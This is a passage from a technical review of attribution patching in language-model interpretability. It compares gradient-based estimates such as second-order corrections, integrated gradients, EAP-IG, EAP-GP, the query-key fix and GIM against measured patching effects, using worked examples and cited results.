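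| Model and task | Plain estimate | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, John and Mary | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
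| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual completion | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

Five steps remove more than 80% of the error on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The better estimates also improve shortlists. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the top five estimates include 83% of the five most important heads, up from 70%.

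Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task behaves like the steep curve. One correction step raises the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, and five steps bring it down to 18.0%. Zhang and Wang attribute the overshoot to unusually large activation changes and report that a third-order expansion also failed there. One step reduced the error in the other 13 combinations of model and task they tested, but a researcher with only the estimates couldn't tell from one step whether it had helped.

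The correction also works for other interventions. In Gemma-2-2B, one step reduced the median error for heads from 16.1% to 3.5% when the new activations came from another prompt, and from 18.3% to 3.8% for zero ablation. When Zhang and Wang swapped whole entities, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the correction reduced the mean absolute error by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

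The gains on factual completion are much smaller. Even with five steps, the errors in the table range from 32% to 64%, and Gemma-2-9B's error falls only from 60.8% to 56.9%.

### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from how the downstream network responds and that the nonlinearity at the patched component matters little. If so, a correction based on a neuron's own activation function would miss most of the error. For MLP neurons patched before the activation function, they compared two second derivatives, that of the metric with respect to the neuron's input z and that of the activation function alone, f″(z). The first was 2 to 66 times as large as the second, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors of more than 750%.

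This comparison leaves out a factor. If G is the function that takes the neuron's output f(z) to the metric, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = G′(f(z)) · f″(z) + G″(f(z)) · f′(z)².

The first term is the local curvature scaled by G′, which measures how strongly the metric depends on the neuron's output. The second comes from curvature downstream. Zhang and Wang compare the entire left side with f″(z) and leave out G′. Because G′ can differ greatly from neuron to neuron, f″(z) could correlate poorly with the total even if the downstream network were linear and all the curvature were local. Leaving out G′ would also make the local correction wrong, since it should be ½G′f″(z)δ². An ordinary backward pass computes G′.

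Much of the path from a neuron to the output is linear. This suggests that local curvature should have considerable influence, since a linear path passes on the curvature of the activation function unchanged except for a constant factor. They also cite this linearity, but as a reason why local curvature should have little influence.

Comparing the same neurons before and after the activation function is a better test, since the downstream network is identical in both cases. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it, so most of the typical error for these neurons comes from the activation function.

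The second-order correction also suggests that downstream curvature is not the main source of the error. It reduced the error from 35.2% to 11.7% before the activation function, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% after it. If downstream curvature were the main source of the 35.2%, most of that error would remain after the function, and the correction would have much more to remove.

Zhang and Wang's claim does hold for attention head outputs. A head's output enters the residual stream through fixed weights and addition, with no local nonlinearity, so any curvature must come from later layers or the metric. The same is true of the residual stream, where one correction reduced the median error in Pythia-410M from 45.4% to 13.6%. Queries and keys differ because they pass through the softmax of their own head.

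### Plateaus in the response

A correction at the starting point cannot account for a nonlinearity further along the patch. Experiments on the residual stream suggest that such nonlinearities are common for large changes.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment that gradually moves the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output typically stays almost constant, changes quickly, and then stays almost constant again. The paper calls the flat parts stable regions. They seem to correspond to differences in meaning, since dissimilar prompts fall into different regions and lead to different predictions. Randomly initialised models have no such regions, and the boundaries become sharper with training and model size.

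Moving between two prompts usually crosses just one of these boundaries, while hundreds or thousands of MLP gates change sign, so the boundaries aren't simply the points where individual neurons switch on or off. The sharp change in output seems to come from many parts of the network acting together.

Other researchers call the flat parts activation plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures their width by pushing an activation towards a random one in small steps and recording the step at which the layer 11 activations are more than 20 away from those in the original run. A later crossing means a flatter plateau. The threshold is arbitrary, so the measure is useful for comparing activations but doesn't give a universal limit below which a patch is safe.

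A perturbation may change both the length and the direction of the activation vector, which can complicate these tests. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by rotating the vector towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed. By default, the perturbation is applied at layer 2 and its effect is measured at the second-to-last layer. The study uses this long distance because earlier work by Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus become more pronounced as more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement.

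A gradient estimate is accurate in absolute terms when the patch stays well inside a plateau, because both the gradient and the measured effect are small. If the patch crosses the plateau's boundary, the estimate can miss a large effect because the gradient at the start is nearly zero. Replacing a whole residual stream is a larger change than replacing a single head's output, so it is more likely to cross a boundary, which fits the pattern of errors across component types.

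Estimates based on derivatives at the starting point can miss almost all of a large change's effect. For example, the smooth step g(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−40(t − 0.5))) rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as t goes from 0 to 1, and 80% of that rise happens within the middle 11% of the interval. The true effect is very close to 1, but the first-order and second-order estimates at t = 0 are both below 0.00001. Restarting the calculation at several points, or sampling the gradient along the way, would have a chance of finding the step.

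The plateau experiments don't show how often this happens in attribution patching. They perturb the whole residual stream and measure changes in the output or in late activations, whereas attribution patching usually estimates how patching smaller components affects a particular metric.

### Averaging the gradient along one component's path

For one component, the fundamental theorem of calculus shows why the average slope that integrated gradients computes converges to the measured effect:

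Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt.

This holds if a researcher changes only this component and lets the later layers recompute. Flat regions, steep regions and changes of direction all receive the right weight.

The placement of the points matters when there are few of them. In the earlier example, f(t) = 1 − e^(−3t), the true change is 0.950. If the interval is divided into ten equal parts, averaging the slopes at the left end of each part gives 1.10, using the right ends gives 0.81, and using the midpoints gives 0.947. All three rules use ten gradients. The error of the midpoint rule shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of points, and that of the endpoint rules in inverse proportion to the number itself.

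This affects the comparison between integrated gradients and the second-order method. Zhang and Wang compare ten gradient points with five second-order steps, counting ten backward passes for each. They found no significant difference on seven of nine combinations of model and task, and an advantage for the second-order method of 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points on the other two. But they don't state which quadrature rule they used. On the toy curve, five second-order steps give 0.88, which is more accurate than both endpoint rules but clearly less accurate than the midpoint rule. The midpoint rule also has a smaller general error bound at the same number of backward passes. Its bound is L‖δ‖³ / (96K²), one sixteenth of the bound for K second-order steps.

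They also report that on Pythia-410M, five second-order steps had an error of 18.0%, compared with 18.5% for integrated gradients with 35 points. They describe this as better accuracy at 3.5 times less compute. However, integrated gradients with ten points had an error of 17.3%, lower than both.

The rise in error with more points is odd, because the estimate should converge to the measured effect. On factual completion, the two methods' errors differ by only 0.1 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.5 in Pythia-410M, yet they remain between 32% and 64%, which is just as puzzling. The methods approximate the same integral in different ways, so their agreement suggests that both are close to it. If so, the remaining error must come from a mismatch between the integral and the effects Zhang and Wang measured, such as a difference in what the two calculations patch. The evidence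 isn't conclusive, because similar average errors don't guarantee similar estimates for each head, and a very sharp step could make both methods inaccurate.

### When a correction costs more than a measurement

Integrated gradients with ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes for one component. Activation patching measures the same effect exactly with a single forward pass. A second-order correction for one component takes one forward and two backward passes, which is also more compute than patching. These methods save compute only if each pass is used for many components.

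Zhang and Wang write that theirs can do this. They compute a single Hessian-vector product for all components together and read off each component's share. On Pythia-410M, this takes 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. The difficulty is that component i's share of the joint product is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

Only the first term belongs in the correction for patching i alone. The sum contains its interactions with every other component.

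Suppose M = ab, with a = b = 1, and a patch sets an activation to zero. Patching a alone changes M by −1, and the plain gradient estimate is also −1. The joint correction adds ½ × (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 0.5, so the corrected estimate is −0.5, half the true effect. The corrected estimates for a and b add up to −1, the effect of patching both. This may be a sensible way to divide a joint effect, but it doesn't predict the effect of patching one component.

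Zhang and Wang's corrected scores on GPT-2 small match measured single-head effects so closely that they probably computed a separate correction for each head. If so, their accuracy figures and their fastest timings describe different calculations. Their claim about scale has the same problem. They estimate that ten-point integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B and call this infeasible. Yet they report results on that model for five second-order steps, which by their own count need the same ten backward passes per head. They must have saved time by sharing passes between heads, which introduces the interaction terms.

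### Moving all the inputs together

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) accepts these interactions in exchange for speed. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and run the whole model on several blends. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ × the average gradient at the input of v over the blends,

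where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. Each blend needs one forward and one backward pass, and those passes supply gradients for every edge. Hanna and colleagues use five blends, so the cost is about five times that of the plain estimate, however many edges the model has.

The EAP-IG score does not converge to the effect of patching one edge, even with unlimited blends, partly because the other components change at the same time. If a and b in the product example both fall steadily from 1 to 0, the gradient with respect to a is b, which averages ½. EAP-IG therefore gives −0.5 for removing a, but the measured effect is −1.

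The other reason is that an internal activation may not change at a constant rate even when the embeddings do. Suppose that an embedding coordinate x goes from 0 to 1, that a = x², and that M = a². Patching a from 0 to 1 changes M by 1. The gradient with respect to a is 2a = 2x², and its average over x is two thirds, so EAP-IG predicts a change of 0.67. No other components are involved, so the error comes from averaging the gradient over evenly spaced values of x and then multiplying by the total change in a.

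Mueller and colleagues describe a variant that interpolates the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so the computation required grows with the model's depth. This avoids the second problem, but components in the same layer still move together. On a benchmark that gives higher scores to circuits that preserve or exceed the model's performance, the version that interpolates the inputs did better than the plain estimate in all 11 combinations of model and task, while the layer-by-layer version did worse in four.

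Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. Its circuits were at least as faithful as those from the plain estimate on all six tasks. Faithfulness was higher by about 0.1 on Greater-Than for small circuits and by at least 0.2 on naming a given capital's country. On subject–verb agreement, the plain estimate produced no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. Many of the selected heads had no incoming edges in the circuit, so the procedure removed them. The circuits also lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, an edge that scored highly under EAP-IG. On the John and Mary task, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

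EAP-IG found better circuits than the plain estimate, but it did not predict the effect of patching a single edge more accurately. Its total error wasn't consistently lower, and the difference between the two methods was tiny compared with the errors. The Pearson correlation between EAP-IG scores and measured effects was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than for the plain estimate. But the plain estimate was better at ranking all edges by measured effect, and EAP-IG had the advantage mainly among the top 50. A researcher who wants to build a small circuit may still prefer EAP-IG.

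The blends also solve a problem with metrics whose gradient is zero on the clean prompt, such as KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues wanted to use KL divergence because it works for any task, but the zero gradient makes every plain estimate zero. On a blended input, the output differs from the clean output, so the gradient is usually not zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives the frequent use of KL divergence in circuit evaluations as another reason for choosing it. A second-order correction would also avoid this problem, since a function can curve upwards at its minimum even though its slope there is zero.

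The placement of the points also matters. Hanna and colleagues' formula uses five blends, from one fifth of the way to the clean prompt up to the clean prompt itself. With KL divergence, the gradient at the last of these is always zero. The formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes the corrupted prompt and stops one step short of the clean one. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints, which require no extra computation. On the toy curve, with t = 0 as the clean end, the three rules give 1.26, 0.69 and 0.94 with five points. Two studies can therefore report different EAP-IG scores because of this choice alone. Midpoints reduce the sampling error, but the score still isn't the effect of a single patch.

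### Choosing a path that avoids flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that many of the points on a straight path contribute little. For one edge on the John and Mary task, they found that gradients were close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path and noticeable only in between. This pattern resembles two plateaus with a transition between them.

Their method chooses the path one step at a time. It starts at the clean activation and computes the squared difference between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation. It then steps in the direction that reduces this difference fastest, dividing the gradient by its length so that a weak gradient doesn't produce a tiny step, and repeats. Finally, it averages the gradients of the metric along the path and multiplies the average by the original difference between the clean and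 corrupted activations.

However, flat regions do not bias ordinary integrated gradients. If the metric barely changes over two fifths of the path, that part should contribute almost nothing. Flat regions are a problem only because a method with five points may place too few of them on the steep part, and adding points would fix that.

For a smooth metric, every path between the same two activations gives the same integral, provided that each gradient is multiplied by the actual movement at that point. EAP-GP doesn't follow a straight line, but it multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference. Its unit-length steps also don't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation. The resulting score is higher for edges whose gradients are large where the output is changing, but it doesn't estimate the measured effect in the way that integrated gradients along one component's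 own path do.

EAP-GP did well at choosing circuits when Zhang, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small with 97.5% of the edges removed.

| Method | Faithfulness, John and Mary (%) | Faithfulness, Greater-Than (%) | Time, John and Mary (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | 56.9 | 96.3 | 12.6 |
| EAP-IG | 62.4 | 97.6 | 49.7 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1 | 99.8 | 232.5 |

The gain on the John and Mary task is large, but with five steps each, the method took almost five times as long as EAP-IG. With the same compute, EAP-IG could have used more than 20 steps, and that comparison would show how much of the gain comes from the new path.

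Using more than five steps sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits worse. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the path starts to oscillate near the corrupted activation, where the gradients that set its direction become small and unstable, and that the normalised steps amplify the noise. Adding steps therefore doesn't bring the score closer to a fixed value, unlike integrated gradients, which gets closer to the measured effect with more points.

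## Saturated attention

Second-order corrections and integrated gradients treat the network after a component as an unknown curve. For queries and keys, part of that curve is known, because the first nonlinear step after them is the softmax of their own attention head. Calculating this step exactly takes little extra compute and removes many of the false negatives among queries and keys. It doesn't solve the problem that arises when a head attends to several tokens that carry the same information. Removing one of these tokens has little effect, because the softmax shifts its share of the attention to the others.

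### The slope of an attention weight

If sⱼ is a head's score for position j (the dot product of the query with the key there, divided by a constant), the softmax gives that position the attention weight

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

Suppose a patch changes only the key at position j. The other scores stay fixed, so the weight pⱼ depends on a single number x, the difference between sⱼ and the logarithm of the sum of the other exponentials. If there is only one other position, x is simply the difference between the two scores. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the softmax then reduces to a sigmoid:

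p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), with slope dp/dx = p(1 − p).

The slope reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the weight is 0.5, and falls towards zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. At x = 6 the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. The head is saturated there, so small changes to the key barely affect the weight. A large change can still have a large effect, as this table shows.

| Score difference, before → after | True change in weight | Gradient estimate |
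|---|---|---|
| 6 → −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| −2 → 6 | +0.88 | +0.84 |
| 0 → 6 | +0.50 | +1.50 |
| 6 → 0 | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| −6 → 2 | +0.88 | +0.02 |

The first two rows use the same two keys but patch in opposite directions. Starting from 6, the estimate is about 45 times too small, but starting from −2 it is nearly right. This is partly luck, since the slope at −2 happens to be close to the average slope over the interval. In the third row the estimate is three times too large and implies that the weight rises from 0.5 to 2, although no attention weight can exceed 1. The estimate can therefore be too small or too large, depending on where the patch starts.

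A second-order correction doesn't help much with the first row. The curvature at x = 6 is almost as small as the slope, and including it only changes the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10.

The accuracy of the estimate can therefore depend on the direction of patching. Suppose a head attends almost entirely to the city name on the Barcelona prompt, and patching in the key from the Beijing prompt would shift its attention elsewhere. Noising takes the gradient on the Barcelona run, where the weight is near 1, so the estimate for that key is close to zero. Denoising takes it on the corrupted Beijing run, where the weight may be on a steeper part of the curve. The gradient also fails to predict the change when a head ignores a token on the original prompt but attends to it after the patch, as in the last row.

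Patching a query is slightly more complicated because it changes all of the head's scores at that position at once. The derivatives of the softmax are

∂pⱼ/∂sⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and ∂pₖ/∂sⱼ = −pₖpⱼ for k ≠ j.

If one weight is close to 1, the others must be close to 0, and all these derivatives are small. First-order attribution can therefore miss the effect of changing a saturated head's query as well as its keys.

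### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. For a query, a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves its queries, then runs the clean prompt and saves its keys and attention weights. She combines the corrupted query with the clean keys to get the weights p′ that the head would have after the patch. The usual backward pass on the clean run supplies the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight. The estimate is

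Δ ≈ Σₖ (p′ₖ − pₖ) × ∂M/∂pₖ.

Suppose that in the first row of the table, the metric rises by 2 for each unit of weight on the city name and does not depend on the other weights. The plain estimate of the patch's effect is then 2 × (−0.02) = −0.04, and the corrected estimate is 2 × (−0.88) = −1.76.

Patching a key changes the attention weights for queries at the same position and all later ones. The corrected estimate for a key therefore applies the formula to each of those queries and adds up the results.

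Done naively, this takes work that grows with T³ for each head, because a prompt of T tokens has T keys, each key affects up to T queries, and each query has up to T weights. Kramár and colleagues reduce the growth to T², the same as for ordinary attention, by using the fact that changing one key leaves the other weights in the same proportions. They need to compute only the new weight on the patched key, whose log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), change by exactly as much as its score. For example, suppose that the weights are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and that a patch lowers the first score by 2.77, which divides the first weight's odds by 16. Those odds fall from 4:1 to 1:4, so the first weight becomes 0.2. The other two share the remaining 0.8 in their old ratio of 3:1, which gives 0.6 and 0.2.

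The correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. Nanda estimates that the plain estimate takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so the total is less than six, however many heads the model has.

### What the fix improves and what stays linear

On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, many of the false negatives in Pythia-12B were queries and keys that greatly changed the attention weights. This is consistent with saturation but doesn't prove it, because a component that redirects attention may also change the rest of the network in ways the gradient misses. The fix's success on these false negatives is better evidence, because the fix changes only how the estimate handles the softmax. The fix also accounted for most of the improvement on these prompts, with GradDrop contributing less.

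This evidence comes from one pair of prompts, but the fix also helped on 120 prompt pairs with different names. Kramár and colleagues recommend the fix for attention components in studies of one pair or many. For neurons patched after the activation function, they recommend the plain estimate when averaging over many pairs, because no nonlinear step immediately follows these neurons.

The corrected estimate still treats everything after the attention weights as linear. The head's output is in fact linear in those weights, because it is a weighted average of the value vectors. If the values stay fixed, the exact change in the weights gives the exact change in the output. The corrected estimate for a query is therefore the same as an ordinary gradient estimate for changing the head's output by that amount. Its errors should be similar to those of estimates for head outputs, which Zhang and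 Wang found to be small for the typical head but large for the most important ones. For a key, the estimate also adds up changes to the head's output at several positions and ignores any interaction between them.

The fix doesn't apply to components that feed into another head's softmax. An early head's output can change a later head's queries and keys, and the early head's estimate still uses the slope of the later softmax. The plain estimate understated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small by a factor of more than four, and the fix wouldn't change that estimate.

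This makes one published comparison hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang report that Kramár and colleagues' combined method, which includes the query-key fix and GradDrop, reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. They measured head outputs, which the query-key fix leaves unchanged, so the improvement must come from GradDrop or from a difference in their implementation, which they wrote from the published description.

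The combined method also did notably worse on the John and Mary task when Kramár and colleagues measured effects by denoising instead of noising, and they have no satisfactory explanation. Saturation in the patched head's own softmax is unlikely to be the cause, because the fix computes that softmax exactly in both directions.

Extending the fix to edges takes more computation. Many edges lead into the same query or key, and each changes it by a different amount, so the attention weights must be recalculated for each edge. Kramár and colleagues calculate that on short prompts this multiplies the number of operations for those edges by about half the prompt length, which is a factor of roughly 50 for a 100-token prompt. They do not test how much the edge estimates improve.

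### When several tokens carry the same information

Even an exact calculation of the attention weights can give a small effect for a key that the head clearly uses. Suppose a prompt mentions Barcelona twice and a head gives each mention a weight of 0.499, leaving 0.002 for everything else. Both mentions supply the same information, and the metric rises by 1 for each unit of weight on either, so the head contributes 0.998 to the metric.

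If a researcher removes the first mention by lowering its score until its weight is zero, the softmax divides the lost weight among the remaining positions in proportion to their existing weights. Nearly all of it goes to the second mention, whose weight rises to 0.996, so the contribution falls by 0.002. If she removes both mentions, all the weight moves to other positions and the contribution falls by 0.998.

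Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and show that it also makes the gradient small. Write gₖ for ∂M/∂pₖ, the rate at which the metric changes with the weight on position k. The derivatives of the softmax then give

∂M/∂sⱼ = pⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Only differences between positions matter in this formula. Raising one score takes weight from the other positions, which has no effect if all positions contribute equally. In the Barcelona example, the two mentions have the same g, so the term for their difference is zero. The remaining term is 0.499 × 0.002 × 1, or about 0.001, although the gradient with respect to the weight itself is 1.

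Edin and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Suppose that every position with a weight above some small threshold ε has the same g. The gradient for the score of any such position j is then at most

ε × pⱼ × Σₖ |gⱼ − gₖ|,

where the sum covers only the positions with weights of ε or less. In real models the values of g are rarely identical, so the gradient becomes small without reaching zero.

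When attention shifts between redundant tokens, patching one key has a small measured effect, and the gradient correctly predicts this. In the saturation that Kramár and colleagues correct, the measured effect is large but the gradient is small, so the estimate is wrong. Their query-key fix also predicts a small effect for redundant tokens, because the change in attention weights it computes includes the shift to the second mention.

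Patching a query, unlike patching a single key, can lower both scores at once. Suppose a new query lowers the scores of both mentions by 8 relative to everything else. Their combined weight falls from 0.998 to 0.143, so the head's contribution falls by 0.855. The plain gradient estimates a fall of 0.016, while the query-key fix gives the correct value. Exact patching therefore reveals the query's effect, even though redundancy hides the effect of each individual key.

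Edin and colleagues argue that a small measured effect understates the importance of each redundant token. They borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping one soldier wouldn't save the prisoner, but both are responsible for his death. They don't extend this argument to components that start contributing only after another has failed, such as backup heads. The argument is persuasive if the goal is to learn what the head uses on the original prompt, but 0.002 is the right answer for a researcher predicting the effect of patching a single key.

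### Changing the backward pass

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), a method from Edin and colleagues, is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies the backward pass in three ways.

The change aimed at redundant attention recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, dividing all the scores by a number T greater than 1 to make the weights more even. With T = 2, the weights in the Barcelona example become 0.485, 0.485 and 0.031. The formula above then gives about 0.015 for each mention instead of 0.001, ignoring a constant factor of 1/T. The two mentions still cancel each other, but the comparison with the rest of the prompt contributes more.

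No derivation shows that this equals the effect of removing both mentions. Edin and colleagues chose the technique empirically, looking for one that approximated joint removal well and gave good explanations. They show that it raises the estimated importance of attention scores with strong self-repair, but this alone doesn't establish that the new estimates are the right size.

A higher temperature also changes gradients when no tokens are redundant. For the saturated head at x = 6, T = 2 raises the slope from 0.0025 to 0.045. It can also lower gradients. If a head puts half its attention on one important token and spreads the rest evenly over 100 irrelevant ones, T = 2 reduces the weight on that token to 0.09 and the slope for its score from 0.25 to 0.08. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature has several effects on the backward pass, so they can't attribute the method's better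 results specifically to correcting for redundancy.

The second change treats the normalisation denominators as constants. The third halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. For example, if a query is 4X and a key is 5X, their product is 20X². At X = 3, the product is 180 and its gradient is 120. The first-order estimate is therefore that setting X to zero lowers the product by 360, which is twice the true fall. Halving the gradient corrects the estimate to 180.

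Halving works in this example because the change removes X. If X falls only from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8, while the plain estimate is 12 and the halved estimate is 6. Halving also fails if a researcher sets the query to zero and leaves the key unchanged, because the plain estimate of 180 is then already correct.

### Better circuits and explanations

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, replacing the ordinary gradients in edge attribution patching with GIM's. They tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks that included name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and they report the best results so far on the benchmark's circuit-finding track. The benchmark suits GIM's purpose because it patches everything outside a circuit at once.

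They also used GIM to find which input tokens a model relied on for its answer. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output falls when the highest-ranked tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answering yes-or-no questions, multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input scored 0.18 on comprehensiveness and 0.71 on sufficiency, while GIM scored 0.69 and 0.23.

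GIM scored best in most combinations of model and dataset, though AttnLRP, which also changes the backward pass, beat it in several. When Edin and colleagues applied the methods to internal layers of the same Llama model, GIM did significantly better in the early layers, but integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones.

Much of the improvement in token rankings comes from the two changes that don't involve the softmax, freezing the normalisation and halving the gradients. They improved both measures in every model and worked much better together than separately. The higher temperature improved results further in most models, but sometimes worsened them in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Gradients in that model were about a hundred times larger than in the others, but Edin and colleagues found no definite evidence that this was the cause.

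### Worse predictions for single heads

Zhang and Wang compared GIM's estimates with the measured effects of patching attention heads one at a time. For the five heads with the largest effects, GIM's average error was higher than the plain estimate's in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The table shows nine of them and the share of the true top five heads that each method placed in its own top five.

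| Model and task | Plain error (%) | GIM error (%) | Plain overlap (%) | GIM overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1 | 54.7 | 87.6 | 74.8 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 34.1 | 81.6 | 72.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, John and Mary | 16.5 | 25.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 30.6 | 77.6 | 67.6 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 41.4 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
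| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.7 | 39.7 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7 | 75.1 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 77.7 | 47.3 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 71.4 | 46.2 | 24.4 |

The exception is Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where GIM had a slightly lower error than the plain estimate but still found fewer of the top heads. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM's top five heads would include, on average, just over one of the five most important heads, compared with more than two for the plain estimate.

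These results are consistent with the benchmark scores because GIM is designed to estimate a different quantity. In the Barcelona example, removing one mention lowers the head's contribution by 0.002, and removing both lowers it by 0.998. A single score for a mention can't both match the small effect of removing it alone and reflect its part in the large joint effect. Zhang and Wang make the same distinction and say their results aren't evidence against using GIM to find circuits. But the plain estimate usually gives a better shortlist to a researcher who plans to patch the top candidates one at a time.

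Halving the gradients may explain part of the error. Patching one head's output usually changes only a small part of the residual stream, and for small changes the plain gradient is already close to correct. GIM will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of a head that acts through the queries, keys or values of later heads. This explanation holds only if Zhang and Wang used all three of GIM's changes. They say they followed the public implementation, but describe only the change to the softmax.

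Their comparison also covers head outputs, not queries and keys, so it tests how GIM handles the softmax in later heads but not in the patched head. In a smaller comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM had a lower error for attention heads than the plain estimate (2.6% against 4.4%). The error appears to be a median over all heads, most of which have small effects. GIM may therefore be more accurate for the typical head but make larger errors on the few with the largest effects.

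## Features with an activation threshold

Attention weights change continuously, even when they change fast, but the activations of many features in sparse autoencoders and transcoders stay at zero until the input passes a threshold and then jump to a positive value. A gradient contains no information about this jump. Gradient estimates are still accurate for the simplest intervention on features, removing one that is already active. They are much less accurate for predicting which other features will switch on or off as a result.

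### ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k

A feature's pre-activation, h, is a weighted sum of the numbers in its input vector. An activation function turns h into the feature's activation. JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues use in their transcoders, outputs h if it is above a threshold θ and zero otherwise. ReLU is the special case in which θ is zero. A top-k function keeps the k largest positive pre-activations at a token position and sets the rest to zero.

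All three functions have a derivative of 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one. The table shows the consequences for a ReLU feature and for a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.

| Pre-activation, before → after | ReLU estimate | ReLU true change | JumpReLU estimate | JumpReLU true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 → 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.2 → 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
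| 1.2 → −1.8 | −3 | −1.2 | −3 | −1.2 |
| 0.8 → 1.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.3 |

In the second row, a patch removes an input that contributes 0.5. The estimate is a loss of 0.5, but the JumpReLU feature falls below its threshold and loses its entire activation of 1.2. In the third row, the patch removes an input that contributes 3. The estimate is a loss of 3, but the true loss is again 1.2, because the activation cannot go below zero. In the last row, the patch adds 0.5 to an inactive feature. The slope there is zero, so the estimate is no change, but the feature turns on with an activation of 1.3.

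The ReLU estimate is wrong only in the third row. ReLU has a kink at zero but no jump, so a small change in the pre-activation can't produce a large error. With JumpReLU, a tiny change can move the activation by about θ if the pre-activation starts close to the threshold.

Corrections for curvature don't help, because JumpReLU's second derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold. Integrated gradients also misses the jump, however many points it uses. In the second row, it would converge to −0.2, the part of the loss that happens before the feature reaches its threshold. To capture the jump, one can estimate the new pre-activation and then apply the activation function exactly, much as the query-key fix does with the softmax.

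In a top-k function, the cutoff also depends on the other features. Suppose k is 2 and three features have pre-activations of 3, 1.2 and 1.1. If a patch lowers the second by 0.2, to 1.0, the second feature switches off and the third switches on at 1.1, although the third's pre-activation hasn't changed. The gradient estimates are −0.2 for the second feature and zero for the third, while the true changes are −1.2 and +1.1.

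### What an edge predicts

The edges into a feature in an attribution graph add up to that feature's pre-activation. Ameisen and colleagues state that freezing attention and normalisation makes the pre-activation linear in the activations of earlier features, leaving the thresholds as the only nonlinear steps in their local replacement model.

Suppose an edge of weight A runs from feature s to feature t, and a researcher removes s without changing anything else that feeds t. There are then three changes to predict:

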